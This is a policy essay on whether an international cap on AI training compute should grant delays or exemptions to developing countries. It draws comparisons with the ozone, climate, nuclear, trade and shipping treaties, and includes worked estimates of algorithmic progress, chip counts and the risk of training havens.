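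### Sharing chips, models or money

If equal limits would leave some states behind, a treaty can compensate them. Claire Dennis and others (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, group the options into sharing resources, sharing models and sharing proceeds. Each could be part of an access provision, but their risks differ.

Sharing resources means providing chips, data or trained people. It does the most for a country that wants to build its own systems, but it also brings that country closest to a banned training run, for which about 120 H100s would be enough. Renting out chips in a monitored data centre reduces this risk but leaves the customer dependent on the chips' owner.

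A country that receives models can use AI without training it. If people use a model over the internet, its developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but may also raise prices or see sensitive data. A downloadable model avoids those problems, but nobody can recall it, and a user may be able to remove its safety filters with a little further training. A sensible treaty would therefore require testing before a model is shared in this form. If a treaty helps poorer countries run models that anyone can already download, it adds little risk.

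Sharing proceeds means paying countries part of the money made from AI. Money alone brings nobody closer to a dangerous training run, and even a country with an unreliable electricity supply can use it. But it does the least for a government that wants technological independence, and the payments might arrive late, as promised climate money did.

A cap could create a source of revenue. Companies that already owned models above the cap would face no new competitors at that level, so those models would become more valuable. A treaty could tax some of that gain and pay it to states that had agreed not to compete. The tax would fall on the companies that gained most from the cap, though they would resist it.

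States may share access to AI for profit as well as out of generosity. Scholefield and colleagues note that Dennis and others think sharing may appeal to leading AI states that want a larger share of the world market. This makes the offer more credible because the giver profits too, but the giver may offer whatever it most wants to sell.

### Closing gaps while widening access

Some proposals call for both stricter safety and wider access. One example is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It argues that AI's risks cross borders, so no country can contain them with its own rules or remain unaffected. It also warns that inconsistent rules leave gaps, and calls for major economies to recognise each other's safety tests so that companies can't exploit the differences.

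The same document calls for equality among countries in developing and using AI. It criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" and claims they have failed to stop AI from spreading. It makes safety the top objective and inclusiveness a precondition for cooperation, and says that each reinforces the other.

The World Internet Conference proposes shared testing platforms, common datasets and a library of risk-assessment tools. These would be useful to regulators in poor countries and would also help close the gaps in supervision that the document warns about.

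Advanced chips are a harder case, because a country that received thousands of them before it could supervise their use would become the kind of gap that worries the conference. Calling safety and inclusiveness mutually reinforcing leaves open whether that country should get the chips or the inspectors first. Scher and colleagues allow chips only under inspection. Governments that dislike American export controls might accept this condition more readily in a treaty they had helped to write, but a council of two great powers would weaken that advantage.

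### What a deal between the United States and China would mean for others

The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 commits neither country to a limit. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so under a cap, the United States would have to give up its lead and China would have to trust that it had done so. Scher and colleagues think that the two governments were not worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and that each would assume the other was hiding chips.

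If the United States and China agreed to pause, they could not leave other countries out for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The likely challengers are states with money, electricity and access to chips. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and India could therefore demand major concessions for joining, but Malawi could not, because the deal would work almost as well without it.

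If the two powers agreed to attach the same condition to their chips and models, the developing countries subject to it would also have less bargaining power, because it would be harder to play one supplier off against the other. The two powers would still need help from others, since most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from a single Dutch company.

The first agreements would probably be much narrower than a cap on training. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with emergency hotlines and joint standards for downloadable models that might help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A hotline would not burden other countries. Standards for downloadable models could, because if a Chinese company had to withhold a model from the public, ministries and universities in those countries that rely on free models couldn't use it either.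 These countries would be affected by an agreement they had no part in negotiating, so a promise of safe substitutes would matter to them well before any limit on training did.

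## What a delay or an exemption would do to a limit on AI training: a worked example

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, and developing countries then win a delay or an exemption like those in older treaties. Scher and colleagues expect models trained below this limit with the methods of mid-2025 to be safe. If they are right, the effect of special treatment depends mainly on how fast those methods improve and where the chips are.

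The example assumes that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its full speed, because it spends time waiting for data and other chips. At this speed, 16 chips need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 1,000 chips need 29 days. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for 16 chips because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of full speed. The example also assumes that all of a site's chips work on a single run and that methods improve at a constant rate.

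### A delay of two years, or of ten

If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a training run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve in two years what takes 9 times as much compute today, and in ten years what takes about 59,000 times as much. If it falls to a sixth each year, the multipliers are 36 and about 60 million.

| Years from now | Value of the same compute, at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | Time for 1,000 H100s to match today's 10^24 run, at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
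|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 29 days | 29 days |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 3 days | 19 hours |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 59,000 | 60 million | 42 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

The last row gives a training time of a fraction of a second, which nobody will achieve, so these rates are meaningless over ten years. A government that agreed to a ten-year delay therefore could not know what it was conceding. The effect of the ozone treaty's delay was far more predictable, because a tonne of CFC-11 did about as much damage in the tenth year as in the first.

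Even a two-year delay could give a state enough time to build a very capable model. A state with 1,000 H100s, which cost about $31 million in 2025, could run them throughout the second year and perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations. With one year of progress at the slower rate, the result would match a run of about 4 × 10^25 operations today. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts the training compute of that year's frontier models at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A fairly small cluster could therefore produce a model in that range before the limit applied to its owner.

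Chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. Together with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would make a fixed budget go about 15 times as far after two years.

Models trained during the delay would still exist after it ended. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes verifying that a model has been deleted as an unsolved problem, because training normally leaves many copies on different machines. The leading downloadable models each take up about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. If late joiners could also keep whatever they had trained before their deadline, as existing developers can under Scher and colleagues' draft, they would have a reason to train as much as possible before then. The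 ozone treaty's baseline years gave countries a similar reason to use more CFCs.

Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. At that pace, the thresholds would change many times before countries with a years-long delay had to comply.

### How fast do training methods improve?

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which examined language models from 2012 to 2023. The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of ability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

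C = k × ln F + b

Here *k* measures how much ability extra compute buys, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models is 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using each family separately gives factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year.

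Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, gives 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Ho's personal best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

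These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest estimate excludes gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for much of the progress. MIRI's estimate includes training done after a model's main run, and measures how quickly later models reach an ability that others have already shown. That rate is more relevant to a developer in an exempt country, who would be trying to catch up, but the estimate is based on only about two years of models.

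Over two years, compute would become 2.6 times as valuable at the lowest of these rates and 3,600 times at the highest. The case against a short delay therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right. A ten-year delay looks bad even at the lowest rate, 1.6 times a year, because compute would still become about 110 times as valuable.

A ban might slow this progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from small language models and found that most had each reduced the compute needed by less than half. The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it grew with scale. An older design needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest result and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that at 2023 scales it would have needed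 about 350 times as much. If progress comes mainly from applying a few ideas at ever larger scales, a limit on scale should slow it.

But that estimate extends results from small experiments to training runs around 100,000 times larger. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 350-fold gain, so developers below the limit could still get much of that gain.

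Barnett's 2025 study gives more reason to doubt that a cap would stop progress. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading downloadable models, and estimated the compute used to develop each innovation. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours. Researchers could therefore have discovered the transformer under a very strict cap, though its full value became clear only at much larger scales. Barnett counts only published successes, so his estimates leave out the compute spent on failed research. He also finds that newer innovations take more compute, so a cap near 10^24 operations might slow progress by 2028.

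An exemption from Scher and colleagues' ban on such research could do more damage than an exemption from their training limit. A laboratory with eight chips in an exempt country could publish a better method, and developers everywhere could then train more capable models without exceeding 10^24 FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that some improvements do not depend on compute, so models below a threshold can keep getting better. Barnett thinks researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

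### How many chips would be exempt?

An exemption has no end date, so its effect depends on how many chips the exempt countries have and how many they will get. The table applies the same chip speed to computing projects from 2025. The figures come from public announcements and press reports, and some of the chips may not have been installed.

| Place | Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
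| Any country: the largest group Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored | 16 | 5 years |
| Malaysia: servers rented by a Chinese company | about 2,400 | 12 days |
| South Africa: first stage of a project by Cassava, an African technology company | about 3,000 | 10 days |
| India: government-subsidised chips for Sarvam, a start-up | 4,096 | 7 days |
| Emirates and Saudi Arabia: American export approval for G42 and for Humain | up to 35,000 each | 20 hours or less |

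The Gulf figure is conservative because it counts Nvidia's newest chips as no faster than H100s. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi is far larger. At its full five gigawatts, it could power roughly 3.5 million H100s, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. Indian companies are also planning data centres of a gigawatt or more.

Sarvam received its chips for six months to build models for Indian languages. In that time the chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 times the limit. The project had an ordinary development purpose, so a government defending an exemption could present it as the kind of work the treaty should protect. But the same chips could train a general model that the treaty bans everywhere else.

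Present holdings are also a poor guide to future ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If that pace has been steady, about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past year. A company that sent only its new chips to exempt countries could therefore have most of its capacity there within about a year.

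### Who would qualify?

Three existing tests of eligibility give very different results:

| | Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol | Self-declaration, as at the WTO | Least developed countries list |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Exempt | Exempt if it claims the status | Not exempt |
| India | Exempt | Exempt if it claims the status | Not exempt |
| United Arab Emirates | Exempt | Exempt if it claims the status | Not exempt |
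| Saudi Arabia | Exempt | Exempt if it claims the status | Not exempt |
| Malawi | Exempt | Exempt if it claims the status | Exempt |

All five countries have claimed developing-country status at the WTO. China promised in 2025 to seek no new special treatment there, but the promise does not cover an AI treaty.

The first two tests would exempt China, one of the two countries that matter most. Chinese companies also make leading open-weight models. In October 2026 Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the best closed models. If China were exempt, a company there could train a model above the limit and publish it, and people in every other country could run it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on just a few.

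Negotiators might copy the Montreal Protocol's original test, consumption per person, instead of its present list of countries. Suppose they exempted any country with less than one H100 for every 10,000 people. India could own up to 140,000 H100s and stay exempt, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about five hours. The United Arab Emirates would lose the exemption at about 1,100 H100s. A per-person measure is a fair way to share out a pollutant whose harm depends on the total emitted, but the danger of a model does not depend on the population of the country that trained it.

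The least developed countries list avoids these problems for now. It leaves out China, India, the Gulf states, Malaysia, South Africa and Kenya. But it would not prevent foreign companies from moving to the countries on the list.

### Moving the training to an exempt country

A foreign company can use an exemption by renting computers, without building anything. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and take it home. With the usual eight chips per server, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. The company did not have to move its headquarters, so renting computers is almost as easy as registering a ship under another country's flag.

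Building a data centre takes longer and needs reliable electricity, fast networks and skilled staff. These requirements keep the poorest countries from becoming training havens, but not permanently. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, mining companies looked for cheap power elsewhere, and within about three years Ethiopia, one of the least developed countries, had become an important location. Bitcoin machines tolerate power cuts and poor internet connections better than AI training does, so the comparison overstates how quickly AI companies could follow, though they would have far more money to spend on solving those problems.

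### Could the gap be closed?

At the assumed speed, about 290 H100s are enough to reach the limit in 100 days, so the number of advanced chips in a country matters even if its share of the world total stays small. Supporters of an exemption can answer that the poorest states hold almost none, but Barnett points out that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

A site of that size would be difficult to find from abroad. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but need help from national authorities to find smaller ones. Even a state exempt from the limit should therefore have to report its chips, as most airlines from exempt countries report their emissions under CORSIA, the aviation scheme.

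A better defence would be for the parties to refuse to send large numbers of advanced AI chips to exempt states, which they could do because so few factories make them. These controls are imperfect, since Epoch AI found trade figures consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. They would still keep most exempt countries well below the scale of the Gulf projects. But the exemption would then do little for those countries, because they would be allowed to train large models without having enough chips to do so.

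If the parties did supply the chips, an exempt member could be more dangerous than a state outside the treaty, because it could buy the chips that Scher and colleagues' draft denies to outsiders and then ignore the limit. A state outside the treaty would have struggled to get those chips, so the usual defence of exemptions, that the state would otherwise have stayed outside and done the same thing, does not work here.

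Governments could also tie the limit to developers and chips instead of places. A company from a member state would have to obey the limit wherever it trained its models, and a supplier would sell or rent chips only to customers who accepted the same condition. The Chinese company in Malaysia would face the limit twice, through its own government and through the owner of the servers. Barnett recommends giving small buyers remote access instead of selling them chips, because this keeps the chips in a few large data centres that are easier to track.

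With both duties in place, the exemption would cover little more than local developers using chips acquired before the treaty. Engineers could still leave a company bound by the limit and found a new one in an exempt country, and a government could still seize a data centre on its territory, but they would have far fewer chips available. This would disadvantage the exempt states. Other countries' rules would prevent them from using the right they had won, so their diplomats would have reason to ask for something more useful.

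### Help that leaves the limit in place

Subsidised access to existing models is probably the most valuable help for a country that has no prospect of training its own. For example, a health ministry could run DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H100s. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), which takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the training speed assumed earlier, the ministry could produce about 750,000 answers of 1,000 tokens a day. The same chips would need five years to train a model at the limit.

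That safety margin depends on training methods improving slowly. If they became three times as efficient each year, 16 chips would do the work of 144 after two years, and the five years would shrink to less than seven months. A donor could respond by changing the conditions if it were paying for access to a monitored data centre, but not if it had given the chips away.

Access to models also carries a risk, because developers can train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. Ho cites an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A subsidised account could therefore help somebody build a capable model below the limit. Suppliers that provide a model over the internet can reduce this risk by watching for unusually large or systematic requests.

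Collections of text and speech in local languages are safer. A set of medical conversations in Swahili makes a model more useful to patients in Kenya and Tanzania but does little to help anyone build a weapon. The methods used to prepare the data need more care because they would work just as well for a general model. Epoch AI reports evidence that two of them, filtering and computer-generated data, have brought large gains in efficiency. A treaty could fund the collections freely while keeping research on more powerful training methods under the same rules as everywhere else.

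Training regulators does the least to bring a country closer to a banned run. Officials who learn to check chip records, read power data and inspect a data centre make it harder for foreign companies to use their country as a haven. A few may learn which signs inspectors look for and sell that knowledge to a company that wants to evade inspection. Test questions about weapons need protection for a similar reason. Both problems can arise in rich countries too.

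## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments have already tried most of the forms of special treatment that an AI limit could use. Eight existing regimes offer developing countries these terms:

| | Who qualifies | What they are spared | For how long | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Developing countries, originally below a limit on use per person | Early cuts | 14 years longer than others for CFCs | A fund pays the extra cost of compliance |
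| Kyoto Protocol | All countries outside Annex I | Emissions targets | No end date | Money for credits |
| Nuclear treaty | Nobody | Nothing | – | Promised access to peaceful technology |
| Chemical convention | Nobody | Nothing | – | Promised freedom of peaceful trade |
| Biological convention | Nobody | Nothing | – | Promised exchange of peaceful biology |
| WTO agreements | Countries that call themselves developing, and the UN's list of the poorest | Some duties and early deadlines | Varies, with some deadlines extended | Training and technical help |
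| Ship efficiency rules of 2011 | Any flag state that chose to grant waivers | The standard for new ships | Ships ordered before 2017 and delivered before July 2019 | A vague promise on technology |
| CORSIA (aviation) | The poorest, small island and landlocked developing states | Offsetting on their routes | Until they volunteer | Training |

The regimes differ as much in how they treat outsiders and check compliance:

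| | Effect on outsiders | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Lose trade in the restricted chemicals | Government reports, trade licences and independent air measurements | Almost complete phase-out, with one large known breach |
| Kyoto Protocol | None | Reports and expert reviews | Most targets met, but world emissions rose |
| Nuclear treaty | Lose most nuclear trade, with an exception for India | International inspections | Four states outside it have nuclear weapons |
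| Chemical convention | Lose trade in the most dangerous chemicals | International inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed |
| Biological convention | None | No inspectors | Compliance largely unknown |
| WTO agreements | No guaranteed access to members' markets | Members' reports and legal disputes | Wide membership, with status still in dispute |
| Ship efficiency rules | Their ships still face the rules in members' ports | Certificates checked in port | One standard for all flags since the waivers ended |
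| CORSIA | None | Airlines' emissions reports | Fair competition on each route, but a weak limit |

### Duties, end dates and penalties

Kyoto and the WTO attach duties to states. The chemical convention attaches them to quantities of chemicals, and the shipping rules attach them to a ship's design. Duties tied to an activity grow with it, but someone has to measure the activity in every country, including those with few trained officials.

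Most of the fixed end dates held. Developing countries' legal use of CFCs ended in 2010, India began granting patents on medicines in 2005, and the shipping waivers expired on time. The main exception is the poorest countries' patent deadline, which WTO members have moved from 2006 to 2034. India had a large drug industry, and the ozone treaty paid factories to convert, whereas many of the poorest countries still lacked the capacity to comply.

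Measured indicators have a shorter record. The ozone treaty stopped applying its consumption test in 1999, before the test could remove any fast-growing economy from special treatment. CORSIA's traffic test will bring India into the scheme in 2027 without any negotiation over India's status.

The cases differ in which side's cooperation is conditional. Under the nuclear treaty and American chip rules, recipients' access to technology depends on their restraint, which gives suppliers influence over them. Under the climate convention, developing countries' restraint depends partly on aid, so they have some influence over donors. The ozone treaty contains both kinds of condition.

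The ozone, nuclear and chemical treaties penalize countries that stay out, and nearly every country has joined them. But nearly every country has also joined the biological convention, which has no such penalty. Wide membership is therefore weak evidence that penalties work, especially where a treaty requires little of its members or has no means of checking what they do.

The kind of harm explains more of the pattern. Every delay or exemption for developing countries in the table concerns pollution or trade, where a small exempt share does limited damage. With weapons, one state could do great harm alone, and none of the three weapons treaties gives poor countries extra time to keep or build them. The treaties offer those countries access to technology instead. In practice, the treaties' exceptions have favoured states that already had weapons. The nuclear treaty recognises five nuclear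 powers, and the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons 16 years after the original deadline.

### Do stricter treaties lose members?

Political scientists have long debated whether a treaty can be both demanding, or "deep", and widely accepted. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had found that states usually keep their promises even when nobody threatens to punish them. The paper responds that compliance may be high because treaties require little.

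Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. The more a treaty cuts tariffs, the more each country can gain by cheating. A 5% cut lasts if cheating brings two rounds of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper treaties therefore need stronger punishment. They suggest that this may be why many demanding treaties have few members, but they leave open whether governments must choose between a strict treaty and a large one.

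Some critics call the Montreal Protocol a shallow agreement, citing research that polluters were already prepared to make the cuts it required. That criticism fits the modest cuts of 1987 better than the complete phase-out that governments agreed to later.

Depth also varies from country to country. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would require almost no change from Malawi and a great deal from the United States. Many countries could therefore ratify an AI treaty before any country with a leading developer had accepted it.

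In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the supposed trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text contained features such as numerical targets, then counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. They controlled for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open to new members.

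| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more | Yes |
| Help open to all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |

Targets seem to have deterred countries, whereas monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Bernauer and colleagues accept that this may be because these provisions are often too weak to worry anyone.

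The 648% increase in ratifications linked to help for developing countries is too large to be the effect of adding aid to a treaty. The study's model predicts 56 ratifications for the Convention on the High Seas, which offers no aid. A 648% increase would bring the total to about 419, more than twice the number of countries in the world. Negotiators probably offer aid mostly in treaties that already need many poor countries to join, and the study cannot rule out this explanation. It also records help only as present or absent, so the ozone treaty and Kyoto count as equally generous, although only the ozone treaty had a fund to pay members' extra costs.

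In *Regime design and cooperation*, Castro (2013) looked more directly at unequal duties, using experts' descriptions of 172 phases in the history of 23 environmental regimes. Treaties with separate categories of members did not attract a clearly larger share of the countries that mattered to the problem. Members ratified 6.6 years sooner on average when their main duties differed, but delayed duties made no clear difference. The share of countries that were members was about 17.5 percentage points higher when developing countries received funding to attend the negotiations. This funding costs little and brings nobody closer to a dangerous technology.

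Castro also found that members complied better with treaties that had separate categories, but that these treaties did less to solve the problems they addressed. Lighter duties could explain both results, since they are easier to meet and achieve less. The evidence for both findings is thin. The second was only weakly significant, and compliance showed no clear improvement when she tested the effect of differing duties directly.

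In a theoretical model by Gilligan (2004), the trade-off between strict duties and wide membership disappears if each state can accept a different level of duty. *Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making* (Farias and Roger 2023) found that only 6% of the environmental treaties it studied treat developing countries differently, but the pattern among them fits the model. Deeper treaties had more members if they included special treatment and fewer if they did not. The treaties with special treatment are also larger and more recent than most, so here too the need for wide membership may have led to special treatment, as well as special treatment attracting members.

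*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa 2022) reviews this research and concludes that strict duties deter countries from joining while aid attracts them. The details are less settled. One study it cites, of 55 agreements, found that those with precise targets had more ratifications, the opposite of Bernauer and colleagues' result. The study also found more ratifications where a treaty took effect only after a minimum number of countries had joined. Such a rule reassures governments that they will not restrain themselves alone, without exempting anyone.

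These findings are less useful for AI than their number suggests. Gilligan's solution lets some states accept looser limits, but in a weakest-link problem the state with the loosest limit determines the outcome. The statistical studies also cover only environmental treaties and mostly count every country equally. Adding thirty countries without large data centres would raise an AI treaty's membership far more than adding the United Arab Emirates, but it would do much less to make a training limit effective.

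### Does special treatment weaken controls?

Special treatment did not always cause the serious damage that its critics can point to in several of these cases. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether special treatment permitted the harmful act, or whether somebody broke a rule or exploited a scheme that nobody could check properly.

| Damage | Did a delay or exemption permit it? | Did poor monitoring contribute? |
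|---|---|---|
| Growth in developing countries' CFC production in the 1990s | Yes | No |
| CFC smuggling | No, but the delay created a price gap that rewarded it | Yes |
| Unreported CFC-11 production after 2010 | No | Yes |
| Emissions growth in countries without Kyoto targets | Yes | No |
| False credits for destroying HFC-23 | No, they came from the credit scheme | Yes, because nobody could observe the true baseline |
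| India's nuclear test in 1974 | No, India was outside the treaty | Yes, because its reactor had no international inspectors |

Kyoto's exemption for developing countries permitted by far the most pollution of the cases, though much of the growth in their emissions would probably have happened without it. Leakage, the shift of emissions to exempt countries, is easier to attribute to the exemption because production moved partly in response to the difference in rules.

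Equal duties also fail when nobody can check them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave it no special treatment, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Downs and colleagues describe how governments limited the oil a tanker could discharge at sea from 1954 to 1978, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Compliance became almost perfect after governments instead required special ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

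An exemption can make monitoring harder, though. While some countries could still make CFCs legally, customs officers had to distinguish legal shipments from smuggled ones. After 2010, almost any new production was suspicious. A limit on AI training that exempted some countries would have the same problem, because a local company's legal training run might look like one that a foreign company had moved there to avoid the limit.

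### Which states joined because of it?

Supporters of special treatment need to show that it brought in states that would otherwise have stayed out, and that those states then accepted a duty that mattered. China and India's decision to join the ozone treaty comes closest to showing both. Supporters credit the fund for that decision, but the trade ban may also have influenced it.

The other cases are weaker. China and India also joined Kyoto, but without targets, so membership did not limit their emissions. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their nuclear weapons programmes mainly because they feared losing American support, although they also stood to lose access to reactors and fuel. Bangladesh, Ghana and Tuvalu voted for the ship efficiency rules in return for only a vague promise of technology. Some poorer states evidently accept a common limit without much compensation if it burdens them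 little.

Castro suggests that special treatment may also make countries that don't benefit from it less willing to join an agreement, and gives the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol as an example. Many countries joined Kyoto without targets, but the United States, then the largest emitter, stayed out, though the exemption for developing countries was not its only objection.

French and Rajamani object to judging special treatment only by how many countries join or comply, because governments also adopted it to make environmental duties fair. On that view, a poor country may deserve help even if it would have joined anyway.

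### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments repaired most of these regimes slowly. The ozone treaty gained its fund three years after countries signed it, and its licensing system after ten. Nuclear exporters took 22 years to adopt their common condition on trade with outsiders. Governments may not have that much time with AI. At the pace reported by the United Nations' scientific panel, the capacity of AI agents for software tasks would double five to nine times in three years, the time it took to create the ozone fund. Falling costs can also weaken a limit that once worked. In 1996 Downs and colleagues saw signs of this in nuclear non-proliferation, as the relative cost of nuclear weapons fell.

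Software is also much easier to copy than anything these treaties restrict. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators and a port can detain a ship, but a trained model can leave a country over the internet, so a trade ban on chips would not keep finished models from outsiders. Breaches would also be harder to reverse. CFC-11 emissions fell quickly once illegal production shrank, whereas closing a data centre would not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded. A copied model needs only chips to run, while a stolen nuclear weapon design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium.

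Very few countries have frontier developers, so a first agreement might need only the United States and China, whereas the ozone treaty needed dozens of producers and consumers. The naval treaty of 1922 is a closer parallel in this respect because it bound only five powers, but several of them cheated. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000, and that a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. An agreement with few members would therefore still need inspections.

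There is also no agreed measure of the harm an AI system may do. The ozone treaty rates each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so governments can add different chemicals together and compare countries' totals. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, which could be the same for a model that forecasts the weather and one that designs viruses, though the second is far more dangerous.

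Without such a measure, governments cannot calculate how much harm an exempt country would add or how large a quota would be safe, and they would find it hard to tell afterwards whether an exemption had done damage. Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air thousands of kilometres from the factories, but nobody can measure a secret model's abilities from a distance. Inspectors would have to test the model itself, and a developer in an exempt country could refuse unless the treaty required developers in all countries to allow testing.
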